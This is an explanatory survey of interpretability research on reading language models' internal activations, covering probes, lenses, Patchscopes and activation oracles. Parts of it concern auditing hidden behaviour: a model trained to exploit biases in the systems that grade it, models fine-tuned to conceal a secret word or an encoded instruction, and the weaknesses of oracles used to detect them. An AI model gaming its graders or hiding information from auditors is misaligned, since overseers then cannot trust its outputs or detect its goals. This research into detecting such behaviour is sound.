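# Whether a language model's internal state can encode information in human language, and how to test it

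## What does it mean for a model's internal state to encode a sentence?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word is. It does this through arithmetic on long lists of numbers, which make up its internal state. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks work inside, now have several methods for turning those lists into English. One of them, the natural language autoencoder, uses one model to describe a list of numbers in words and another to rebuild the numbers from the description. When such a method produces a sentence, people tend to say that the internal state "encoded" it. This can mean quite different things, some easy to establish and some very hard.

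### From tokens to vectors and back

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token's vector, an ordered list of typically thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so the vector for a word late in a sentence can include information about a word near the start. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector separately, and a good deal of factual recall seems to happen there.

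Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it. Leaving aside some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the vector for a token after layer $\ell$ as a running total:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

Here $h_0$ is the vector the model looked up at the start, and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the updates from the attention and MLP parts of layer $k$. Researchers call this total the residual stream. An activation, also called a hidden state or internal state, is the residual stream's value at one layer for one token.

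After the last layer the model multiplies the final token's vector by a matrix that has one row for each token in its vocabulary. This yields a score $z_i$ for every token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The software picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. (Applying the same final step to a vector from an earlier layer gives the logit lens, the simplest way of getting words out of a hidden state.)

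Many models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. The model writes these steps as ordinary text that a person can read, choosing each token from a fixed vocabulary and taking it back in as input. An activation is a vector of thousands of numbers that isn't limited to that vocabulary, and a model can carry an intermediate result in its activations without ever writing it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that when Claude works on a multi-step maths problem, the intermediate steps appear in its internal state in the right order.

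### Three claims in one word

Suppose a researcher says that an activation encodes the sentence "the user is testing me". At minimum, this could mean that some decoder produces the sentence more reliably with the activation than without it. A more ambitious reading is that the activation is organised like language, with parts that stand for "user" and "testing" and that combine in other activations much as the words combine in other sentences. The researcher may also mean that the model uses the content, so that changing it would change the later computation and the output to match.

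A sentence can be recovered from a representation that has none of the sentence's structure. Suppose we represent each sentence in a list of a million by its line number. Anyone who has the list can turn 48,213 back into "The dog chased the cat" without error. But no digit of 48,213 stands for the dog, and the number for "The cat chased the dog" might be 7, because the words and their order are stored only in the list. A powerful decoder can supply the language in the same way. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) makes the general point that if a representation loses nothing about the input, a sufficiently expressive decoder with enough training data can learn any task on top of it. A decoder that is itself a large language model is very expressive.

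The usual starting point for describing language-like organisation in a vector is the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and an activation is roughly a weighted sum of these directions, $h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$. A sparse autoencoder is a network used to find such directions. It learns a large dictionary of them and rebuilds each activation from only a few. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that its training does not reward directions that people can understand. A person or another model therefore has to label the directions afterwards.

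The evidence for the hypothesis is mixed. Barez and colleagues cite many concepts for which simple linear methods work and a growing list of representations that are not linear, and they treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation. Even if it held everywhere, finding a direction for each word in a sentence would not show that a state encodes the sentence. A sum has no order, so the directions for "dog", "cat" and "chase" add up to the same vector whichever animal did the chasing. A state could distinguish the two cases, for instance with separate directions for a dog that chases and a dog that is chased, but showing that it does would take further evidence.

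### Information that a model never uses

Information can be recoverable from a model's activations without the model using it. Most of what researchers know about this gap comes from probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts one property, such as whether the main verb is in the past tense, from a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. Researchers train the probe on labelled examples without changing the model.

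*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) describes a toy task in which a network classified pairs of strings by whether they began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. A randomly chosen half of the strings also contained a *c* at a random later position. The network needed only the first letters, so the *c* had no bearing on the answer. A probe on the network's internal vectors still identified the strings containing a *c* with accuracy well above chance.

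They found the same thing with English, using natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense could not help with any answer, and others on the same number of ordinary pairs. For one architecture, a tense probe scored 82.8% on the past-tense networks and 82.9% on the ordinary ones, where guessing gives 50%. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. With random word vectors instead, the two scores fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance and almost equal. These were small recurrent networks, which predate the transformer, but the problem probably persists in transformers, because a residual stream accumulates updates and can easily retain information left over from earlier processing.

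A probe may also learn the task itself instead of reading information already in the model's activations. Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks to measure this. In their real task, the probe labelled each word with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 and used that label wherever the word occurred. Because the labels are random, a probe can only memorise the label for each word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

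| Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes are about equally accurate on the real task. But the large MLP learns arbitrary labels nearly as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is weak evidence of how ELMo represents grammar. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but clearly more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

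A weakness of control tasks is that a high score partly reflects information in the activation, not just the probe's ability to learn arbitrary labels. This is because the random label depends on which word it is, and the activation encodes word identity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a probe made by prompting a language model. The probe scored 74.5% on random labels, which made it look like the least selective method in the comparison, although other checks had suggested the opposite.

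*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) uses a stricter standard for the word "encode". It studies cases where a model's hidden state favours the right answer to a question about cause and effect but its yes-or-no output does not. A linear readout has to recover the answer from the hidden state. It also has to give the opposite answer when the researchers reverse the causal direction in an otherwise near-identical question, which rules out a readout that responds to wording. Sham readouts and random directions have to stay at chance. Together, these results are about as strong as evidence of recoverability gets, even though the model still answers incorrectly in the cases of interest.

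### Testing for use

To find out whether a model uses some content, researchers have to change the content and see whether the output changes. They can remove it, for example by subtracting from an activation $h$ its component along the direction $w$ that a linear probe has learned, which leaves $\tilde h = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2} w$. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) removed linguistic properties from the activations of BERT, an early transformer, and found no correlation between how well a probe could detect a property and how much the model's word predictions depended on it. An unchanged output doesn't prove that the model ignores the information, since it may hold a second copy elsewhere, and a changed output may be due to other damage from the removal.

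In steering, the researcher adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs, $\tilde h = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and looks for a change in behaviour. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) steered the Pythia models, which have published snapshots from throughout training, along probe directions. Across six sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, a probe could pick out the target variable almost perfectly from step 1,000 of 143,000. At that point the largest model's own output scores barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Steering along the probe's direction had no more effect than steering along a random one in 43 of 48 combinations of model and snapshot, and in four of the other five it made the answers worse. Xun used a simple edit, adding one vector at one layer, so the models may well have used the variable through some other direction.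 The result undermines the assumption that a direction that works for reading a variable also works for steering.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a single probe that other researchers had built to detect truth. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer falsely when judging statements true or false. They used a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into features, which are directions that have labels or could be given them. They ranked the features by how closely each lined up with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing 16 shared features flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 flipped it on 27%. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. On statements not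 used for the ranking, the gap was narrower, at 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones. The probe-only features therefore had some effect on the answer, but they were a poor guide to what drove it.

Because of results like these, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, and then using interventions to confirm them.

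### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe the best-known intervention of this kind in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's production models, the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model might have worked out the state first and then its capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from its training text. The output doesn't show which, because the model wrote down no intermediate step.

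To look for the step, the researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate Haiku's MLP layers with 30 million features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. They used this substitute to draw an attribution graph, a map of which features raised the activity of which others on this one prompt. Features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", which combined with features for "capital" to activate features that promote the word "Austin". A shortcut that skipped the "Texas" features operated at the same time.

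They then intervened on the original Haiku. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features, left the features for naming a capital largely unchanged, and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it answer with something other than a capital. In the decisive test, they suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on "California" features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

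This is strong evidence of use, because the answer changed just as we would expect if the label "Texas" were correct. It is also weak evidence of language-like organisation, because the new state combined with the unchanged "capital" to give the right answer. But replacing Texas with something other than a US state sometimes required a much stronger intervention.

The experiment supports only limited conclusions about Haiku because the graph describes the transcoder, a substitute model that reproduces Haiku imperfectly. The researchers filled the gaps with error terms that nobody can interpret and took the attention patterns from Haiku without explaining them. Šekrst and Geld grant that the test is partly independent of the substitute, because "Sacramento" came from Haiku itself and a badly wrong substitute would tend to predict effects that then failed to appear. But the features the researchers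 manipulated still belonged to the transcoder. The experiment shows that changing a particular bundle of numbers changes the answer as though the question were about a different US state. It does not show whether Haiku has a distinct part that corresponds to that bundle, or how much of the computation the graph missed.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method worked on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these. Each example also took a lot of sorting and labelling by hand to establish the role of a few concepts in one short prompt.

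## Do hidden states already resemble words?

The Dallas experiment needed a substitute network and a lot of hand labelling. Other methods take much less work and get words out of a model using little more than the parts it already has. The simplest needs no training and often works, which suggests that hidden states already resemble words to some degree, though it is harder to say how closely.

### Reading words from the middle layers

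A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, in a post called *interpreting GPT*. To use it, a researcher runs the model on some text and takes the activation $h_\ell$ for one token at a middle layer. They rescale it with the model's final normalisation step, multiply it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which the model normally uses to score tokens after its last layer, and apply softmax:

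$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

The lens gives each token in the vocabulary the probability it would have if the updates from all layers after $\ell$ were set to zero.

nostalgebraist tried this on a 48-layer version of GPT-2, using the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early guess would have completed the last word as "autoreceptor", and later layers settled on "autoregressive", which was correct. After "model with 175", an early guess was "million", where the abstract has "billion". Typically the first few layers gave nonsense or a word of roughly the right type, and by the middle of the network there was a decent guess that later layers refined. But when a text repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the second "plasma" became the top guess only in the very last layers, even though the model could have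 copied it from the earlier sentence.

A model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute exactly the same output, but the lens would then produce gibberish. nostalgebraist argues that the lens works because each layer adds to the vector it receives, which tends to keep the same coordinates in use throughout, and because a common training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones.

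The logit lens also has nothing to train, so it can't memorise labels the way Hewitt and Liang's large probe did. When it produces a sensible word, the activation points towards that word's row in the unembedding matrix. We learn very little from nonsensical output, because the activation may still encode the information in other coordinates.

The logit lens produces nonsense fairly often. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that for two models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often the input token. The logit lens can also systematically favour some words. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average predictions differed from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the final predictions of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ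 by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

Their alternative, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ translates the layer's coordinates into those of the last layer, and the vector $b_\ell$ stands in for what the later layers add on average. Training keeps the model fixed and adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring $p_\ell$ as close as possible to the model's final prediction. Because the target is the model's prediction and not the right answer, training does little to teach the lens anything the model hasn't learned. The lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted the next token better. When Belrose and colleagues removed the directions that most affected the lens's output, the model's output also tended to change disproportionately.

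The drawback is that training rewards the tuned lens for agreeing with the final output. If a middle layer represents "Texas" on the way to "Austin", the lens does best by producing "Austin". Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), report that it does tend to skip ahead in this way. They propose the Jacobian lens, which replaces $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$ with $J_\ell h_\ell$, where

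$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The derivative measures how a small change to the activation at token $t$ would change the last layer's vector at the same token or a later one, $t'$. The average covers token positions and a thousand prompts. The lens therefore ranks words by how strongly the activation would generally push the model towards writing them now or later.

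In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy out a sentence about an old painting while working out $3^2 - 2$. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens gave "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven", and in the final layers the rest of "crookedly". The sentence it was copying contained no numbers. This is fairly good evidence that middle layers can hold words that the model is neither reading nor about to write.

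The Jacobian lens isn't always better than the logit lens. A post on the forum LessWrong, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, compared the two on two small versions of GPT-2. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in one version and at 22 of 23 in the other. GPT-2 is far smaller than Claude, so this doesn't refute the findings on Claude.

### Getting the model to describe its own activations

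All three lenses produce a ranked list of tokens. In early 2024, two groups published methods that produce free text instead. Both methods save an activation from one run of a model, then run the model on a second prompt that contains a placeholder. At a chosen layer of the second run, they overwrite the placeholder's activation with the saved one. The model then continues the prompt as usual.

Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, used second prompts along the lines of "[X] Please repeat the previous message", where [X] is the placeholder. They worked mostly with Llama-2-70B-Chat, repeated the placeholder five times and inserted the activation at layer 3. One problem was that the model often kept writing after it had described the activation. If it writes "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation might contain all of that or only "Mount Everest". They therefore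 gave each token $t_i$ of the description a relevancy score:

$$r_i = P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}, h) - P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i})$$

Here $I$ is the second prompt, $t_{<i}$ is the text written so far and $h$ is the inserted activation. A token scores zero if it would have been just as likely without the activation.

To check the descriptions against known facts, Chen and colleagues used short synthetic stories from a text-based game, in which an object ends up in one of two states. They took the activation at the last mention of the object and told the model to choose between the two states. It chose correctly 60–80% of the time, depending on the layer, which is a modest improvement on the roughly 50% expected from guessing. A linear probe trained on 100 examples did about as well.

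Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, treat this as one case of a general scheme in which the researcher can choose the second prompt, the layer at which to insert the activation, a transformation to apply first, and even a different model to read it. The logit lens fits the scheme as an insertion at the last layer with no transformation. One of their prompts shows tokens being repeated, as in "cat → cat; hello → hello", and ends with the placeholder. From about layer 10 onwards, this prompt predicted the output of four models better than the logit lens or a version of the tuned lens did. On twelve tasks of extracting a fact about a named thing, their method clearly beat trained probes on six and did about as well on five. They also followed the last token of "Alexander the Great" through the layers. The descriptions from successive layers went from Great Britain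 to the Great Depression before reaching Alexander, so the model seems to need several layers to combine the words into a name.

The output depends heavily on the second prompt. "Tell me facts about X" tends to produce a description, while "The capital of X is" tends to produce a city. If the activation identifies France, the model can supply "Paris" from its own knowledge during the second run. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that computation after the insertion can add information. A correct answer therefore shows only that the model can get from the activation to "Paris", which may not have been in the activation itself.

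The choice of layers also matters. An activation from too early a layer may not yet represent the whole name, as with Alexander. The second run also has to process a vector from a different context and often a different layer. Barez and colleagues point out that such a vector can be unlike anything the model processed in training.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much this affects scores. The usual way to score Patchscopes is to insert the activation at every layer in turn and count a success if any output contains the answer. Scored this way, with activations from its first 15 layers, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 38% on six kinds of factual question. The average fell to about 12% when the activations came only from layer 15 and were inserted only at the first layer. For questions about which sport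 an athlete plays, the score fell from 73% to 22%. Even with the more generous scoring, the model did no better than it did from the input text alone.

### English, or concepts that lie near English?

If middle layers resemble words, we can ask which language the words are in. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, examined Llama-2, whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. In one task, the prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as "fleur", for the model to translate. The right answer was "花" ("flower"). The researchers chose answers that were a single token in both Chinese and English, so that the logit lens gave a probability for each version directly.

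In the 7-billion-parameter model, the last layer correctly ranked "花" first, but the lens gave "flower" in the middle layers, although the task involved no English. Averaged over many such prompts, the 80 layers of the largest model fell into three stretches:

| Layers | Uncertainty about the next token | Alignment with the vocabulary | More probable version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | neither |
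| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises to about 30% | Chinese |

The maximum entropy over Llama-2's 32,000 tokens is about 15 bits, so the lens gives almost no information in the first half of the layers. "Alignment" measures how closely an activation lines up with the vocabulary's output vectors, relative to how closely those vectors line up with one another. The tuned lens would have been unsuitable here because its training would have led it to turn "flower" into "花".

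English also came first when the target language was French, German or Russian. The exception was a task in which the model only had to repeat a Chinese word. In that task, the Chinese version rose at least as fast as the English one.

Llama-2 may translate the problem into English, solve it there and translate the answer back. Wendler and colleagues prefer another interpretation, in which the middle layers represent concepts that belong to no language but lie closer to English words than to words in other languages, because English dominated the training text. They point to the low alignment, which means that much of a middle-layer activation has little to do with the score of any word. But the logit lens can't distinguish between these interpretations, because it expresses every activation in tokens. A language-neutral concept of a flower that lay nearest to "flower" would look just like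 the English word.

Several later studies at least partly support the language-neutral reading. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) summarises research, including Lindsey and colleagues' 2025 study of Haiku, that found language-specific features mostly in the first and last layers and language-neutral ones in between. Most of the neutral regions still leaned towards English, and some researchers, including Schut and colleagues (2025), conclude that models reason in English.

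Results from an audio model give a reason to doubt that models always work in English. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) applied a lens to 948 clips, with both clips and prompts in English. For a music clip, the readouts included the word for music in English, Chinese, Spanish, German and Italian at once. Across about 864,000 readouts, the top word was English 52.6% of the time and Chinese 38.5%, which would be strange if the model were working in English. The Chinese for "music" was the top readout at some point in 30% of the music clips but only 6% of the others, so the Chinese words weren't just common tokens that turn up everywhere.

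The lean toward English also differs between models. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) used the logit lens on the first token that three reasoning models wrote, and found that Qwen-3 shifted to English at an earlier layer than Swallow and CAT-Thinking. Swallow and CAT-Thinking looked similar until the last few layers, where Swallow moved to English and CAT-Thinking moved away from it. The paper suggests that the models choose Japanese fairly early in the network, but this late split is at least as consistent with a late choice.

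All of this evidence comes from reading activations, but Qian and Scherrer (2026) changed them in *Language Defaults Before Content*. They found passages that Gemma-3-4B, a 34-layer model, translated well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, and badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They copied the activation of the last prompt token from the successful run into the failing one, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied in the activation from the successful translation of an unrelated passage.

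When only the successful run was meant to produce English, copying its activation at layer 16 usually switched the output to English, whether the activation came from the same passage or an unrelated one. In both cases, the gain in overlap with the correct English translation rose from about 8 points at layer 15 to 28.5 at layer 16, on a 100-point scale. The source passage mattered only from layer 17 onward. Accuracy on a multiple-choice reading test also jumped at layer 17, from 22% to 71%, when the copied activation came from the same question. Activations from other questions never did much better than chance.

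Switching the output to a language other than English mostly required copying at layers 22–24, and it worked less often. At best, 44% of outputs changed from Khmer to Chinese and 12% from Norwegian Nynorsk to Swedish. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same order, with English first, content one layer later, and the final language much later.

So in these models the default to English is largely separate from the content of the passage, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the middle layers just hold an English sentence. This doesn't show that the content is language-neutral, because the main tests of content kept the output language the same or required only a letter as the answer. Qian and Scherrer also changed only one token's activation at a time, so their results show when information becomes available at that token but not where the model computes it. Still, together with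 the audio results, their experiment makes the "concepts near English" reading more plausible than a literal translation into English and back.

### A list of words is not a proposition

Gurnee and colleagues used a lens to get the words "reward" and "bias" from the activations of a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit the biases of the systems that graded it. These words are informative to someone who knows about the training, but anyone else couldn't tell whether the model was planning to exploit a bias, had noticed one in the text or was trying to avoid one. To be true or false, a proposition has to specify how its parts relate. The list has no subject or verb, and nothing in it marks negation or doubt. The activations may contain those relations, but a ranking of tokens can't express them.

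The vocabulary is a further restriction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) notes that lenses and sparse autoencoders can both describe an activation only as a weighted sum of items from a fixed list. Many concepts take more than one token. Barez and colleagues give the example of "photoperiodism", which a model may split into pieces. If only "photo" appears, it could equally be part of "photograph".

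Any short list of words also leaves much of the activation unexplained. Gurnee and colleagues approximated activations with small sets of Jacobian-lens directions, typically no more than 25, and these sets accounted for at most 10% of the variance at any layer. The rest may include grammar, context and intermediate results that have no single-word name.

SelfIE and Patchscopes produce whole sentences, but the model reading the activation is good at making sentences from very little information. A high relevancy score for both "dog" and "cat" would show that each word depended on the activation, but not that the activation specified which animal chased the other. The model also hasn't been trained to read inserted activations, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that training a model for the task works substantially better.

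## How is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations?

To train a reader, researchers need activations paired with true statements about them, but people can't write those statements by looking at thousands of raw numbers. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) therefore give the target model a prompt with a known property, save the activations it produces, and train a second model to answer questions about that property from the activations. They also use the name LatentQA for the task of answering open-ended questions about activations.

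### Taking the answer from the prompt

Suppose the property is speaking like a pirate. An ordinary language model writes an instruction, such as "Answer as a pirate would", and a matching question, such as "How will the assistant speak?", with the answer "Like a pirate". The target model receives the instruction and then an unrelated user message, such as "How do I boil an egg?" While it processes this text, the researchers save its activations at one layer.

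The reader starts out as a copy of the target model. Its prompt contains some placeholder tokens followed by the question "How will the assistant speak?" As in Patchscopes, the researchers overwrite the placeholders' activations with the saved ones, but they then adjust the copy's weights to make the right answer more probable, which means minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid q, H, a_{<t})$$

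Here $H$ is the set of saved activations, $q$ is the question and $a_t$ is the answer's token at position $t$. The target model doesn't change during training. After training on many examples with different properties, the reader should be able to answer questions about activations it hasn't seen.

The training data includes activations from the instruction, but also from the user's message alone or from the message and the reply. If the activations always came from the instruction, the reader could do well just by recovering the word "pirate" from the place where it appeared. Nothing in "How do I boil an egg?" suggests pirates, so a reader that gets only the activations from that message has to use whatever the target model's attention carried over from the instruction.

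Unlike the model in Patchscopes, the reader model is trained on inserted activations. Barez and colleagues still question how well it will generalise beyond the kinds of example in its training data.

### A million examples

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tested how far it does generalise. An activation oracle is a LatentQA reader meant to answer any question about any activation from its target model, and they trained theirs on a broader mixture of tasks:

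| Training task | Examples | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the system prompt | 64,000 | What is the assistant's tone? |
| Yes-or-no classification | 336,000 | Is this a negative review? |
| Predicting nearby text | 600,000 | Which tokens came just before this? |

The first task reuses Pan and colleagues' data, which involves system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. The second turns seven existing datasets into plain English questions on subjects such as sentiment, verb tense and whether a statement is true. For the third, the researchers save the activations of one or more consecutive tokens from a web page or a chat and ask for the tokens just before or after them. The answer is in the original document, so this task can use any text and needs no labelling.

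They also changed how the activations enter the reader. When they overwrote the placeholders after the second layer, the activations in those positions grew about 100,000-fold during training. So they add the saved activation $v_i$ to the placeholder's own activation $h_i$ instead, after scaling it to the same length:

$$\tilde h_i = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

This means that the oracle gets the direction of the saved activation but not its size.

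More varied training data helped. The full mixture scored best in ten of twelve combinations of model and test, and was within the margin of error of the best in the other two. Adding tasks also adds examples, so Karvonen and colleagues ran a comparison on Qwen3-8B with the total fixed at 400,000 examples. Replacing 60% of them with text prediction improved most of the scores, even though it left far fewer direct questions and answers. Increasing the total to the full million examples improved the scores again.

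### Secrets from fine-tuning

The harder tests used target models that had been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a narrow set of examples. The oracles had been trained only on activations from the original models.

In one test, based on the game Taboo, each of 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B had learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The researchers told the model to reveal the word, which it didn't do, then passed its activations to the oracle and asked, "What is the secret word in this text?" In another test, Llama-3.3-70B had learned to follow an extra encoded instruction and keep its content secret. The baselines are the best earlier methods that use a model's internals, such as the logit lens and sparse autoencoders.

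| Hidden information | Oracle | Best earlier internal method |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo word | 21% | 4% |
| Encoded instruction | 59% | 52% |
| Subject of harmful fine-tuning | 2 out of 5 | 2 out of 5 |

An oracle was also about 97% accurate at identifying the gender that a model had learned to assume for its user. But it did worse on the encoded instruction than having the model complete a sentence like "The secret is...", a method that needs no access to the model's internals.

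For the last row of the table, the researchers fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take risks in extreme sports. They gave each fine-tuned model and its original the same harmless request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, then subtracted one set of activations from the other. The oracle described the difference, and an AI agent used ten of these descriptions to guess what the fine-tuning had been about. A score of 2 means that the agent identified the general subject, such as finance, but didn't notice that anything was wrong with the advice. Karvonen and colleagues argue that higher scores may have been impossible because five of the six models behaved almost normally on other subjects. Even so, the result shows only that an oracle can help find the topic of the fine-tuning, not that it can help find a harmful goal.

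The Taboo result is the most impressive of these, because the word appears in neither the prompt nor the reply. But 21% is still low, and the score depends heavily on which activations the user gives the oracle. A reader trained only on the system-prompt questions scored 4.4% with activations from the whole prompt and 21.6% with a single activation, from the token that opens the assistant's turn. Switching to that token improved its score about as much as training on the full mixture did with whole-prompt activations. The choice of layer can matter even more. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) trained an oracle for a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B. On the same secret-word task, it scored 6% with activations from halfway through the network and 41% with activations from three-quarters of the way through. Researchers who know the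 secret can try every setting and keep the best one, but an auditor looking for an unknown secret can't tell which setting is best.

### Vague answers and confident guesses

Early in 2026, researchers at MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, tried the published oracles for Qwen3 models on tasks closer to practical safety work and found the oracles hard to use. An AI judge classed 49.4% of 77 answers about the target model's reasoning as vague or generic, which makes them hard to disprove and not very useful even when correct.

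Other answers were specific but false. When the researchers asked what result the target model was about to give for an arithmetic problem, the oracle kept answering "10" and "12", whether the true answer was 138 or −8369. When they asked why the target model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, about 10% of the oracle's answers were both correct and specific, and a language model that saw only the preceding text could have given roughly half of those.

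In another test, the oracle received activations from identical phrases in two kinds of run. The target model had everything it needed to solve a problem in one kind and lacked a crucial fact in the other. The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases. This looks like text inversion, in which the oracle recovers the words from the activations and bases its answer on those words.

The oracles had some success. When the MATS researchers steered the target model towards talking like a pirate, so slightly that another language model detected nothing odd in its output, the oracle still detected a change. It also did fairly well when it could choose from a list of plausible answers.

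The wording of the question also makes a large difference. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), a paper on whether models settle on an answer before they reason, included a test that should have been easy because the activations covered tokens in which the target model had already written its recommendation. The oracle answered correctly in 2 of 16 cases when asked "What answer is this model going to give?" and in 7 of 16 when asked "What is the model recommending?" about the same activations. It passed the test only with a question that named the possible answers. With so few cases, the size of the effect is uncertain, but an oracle's failure to find something clearly can't count as evidence that it isn't there. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) similarly distinguishes what an activation represents from what an oracle can put into words, and reports that fine-tuned oracles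 can have blind spots for particular concepts.

An oracle would be more useful if it could indicate when it was guessing. Torrielli and colleagues tested this with secret words on four oracles, which were right between 17% and 65% of the time. Asking an oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 gave no useful information. For a model hiding the word "blue", one oracle reported 100% confidence in both a correct answer and an incorrect one.

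Asking the same question 20 times and counting how often the most common answer came up worked much better. In the "blue" example, this gave 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the incorrect one. Giving the oracle 20 candidate words and comparing the probabilities it assigned to them worked best, and more than doubled the accuracy on one oracle. When an oracle writes freely, generic words such as "secret" can take probability away from the right answer. But to use the candidate method, an auditor must first list 20 words that include the right one, which is much of the task.

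### Better questions

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the trouble to three faults in the system-prompt questions that oracles inherited from LatentQA. Many of the questions ask about a detail of a complicated prompt that probably can't be recovered from the activations. The questions are also about what the prompt said, while users of an oracle mostly want to know about the model's own reasoning. Finally, an old model, OpenAI's o1, wrote the questions.

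The first fault is probably the main cause of the guessing. If an activation doesn't determine the answer, a reader can still reduce its training loss by giving the most common answer to that kind of question. "I can't tell" is never the right answer in the training data, so training never rewards the reader for saying it.

For the new data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took a chain of thought that the target model had written and split it in two. It then wrote a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part but might be answerable from the first part's activations. A good question might be about an objection that the model is about to raise but hasn't yet hinted at. Sonnet didn't see the activations, so it could only make an educated guess about whether they contained the answer.

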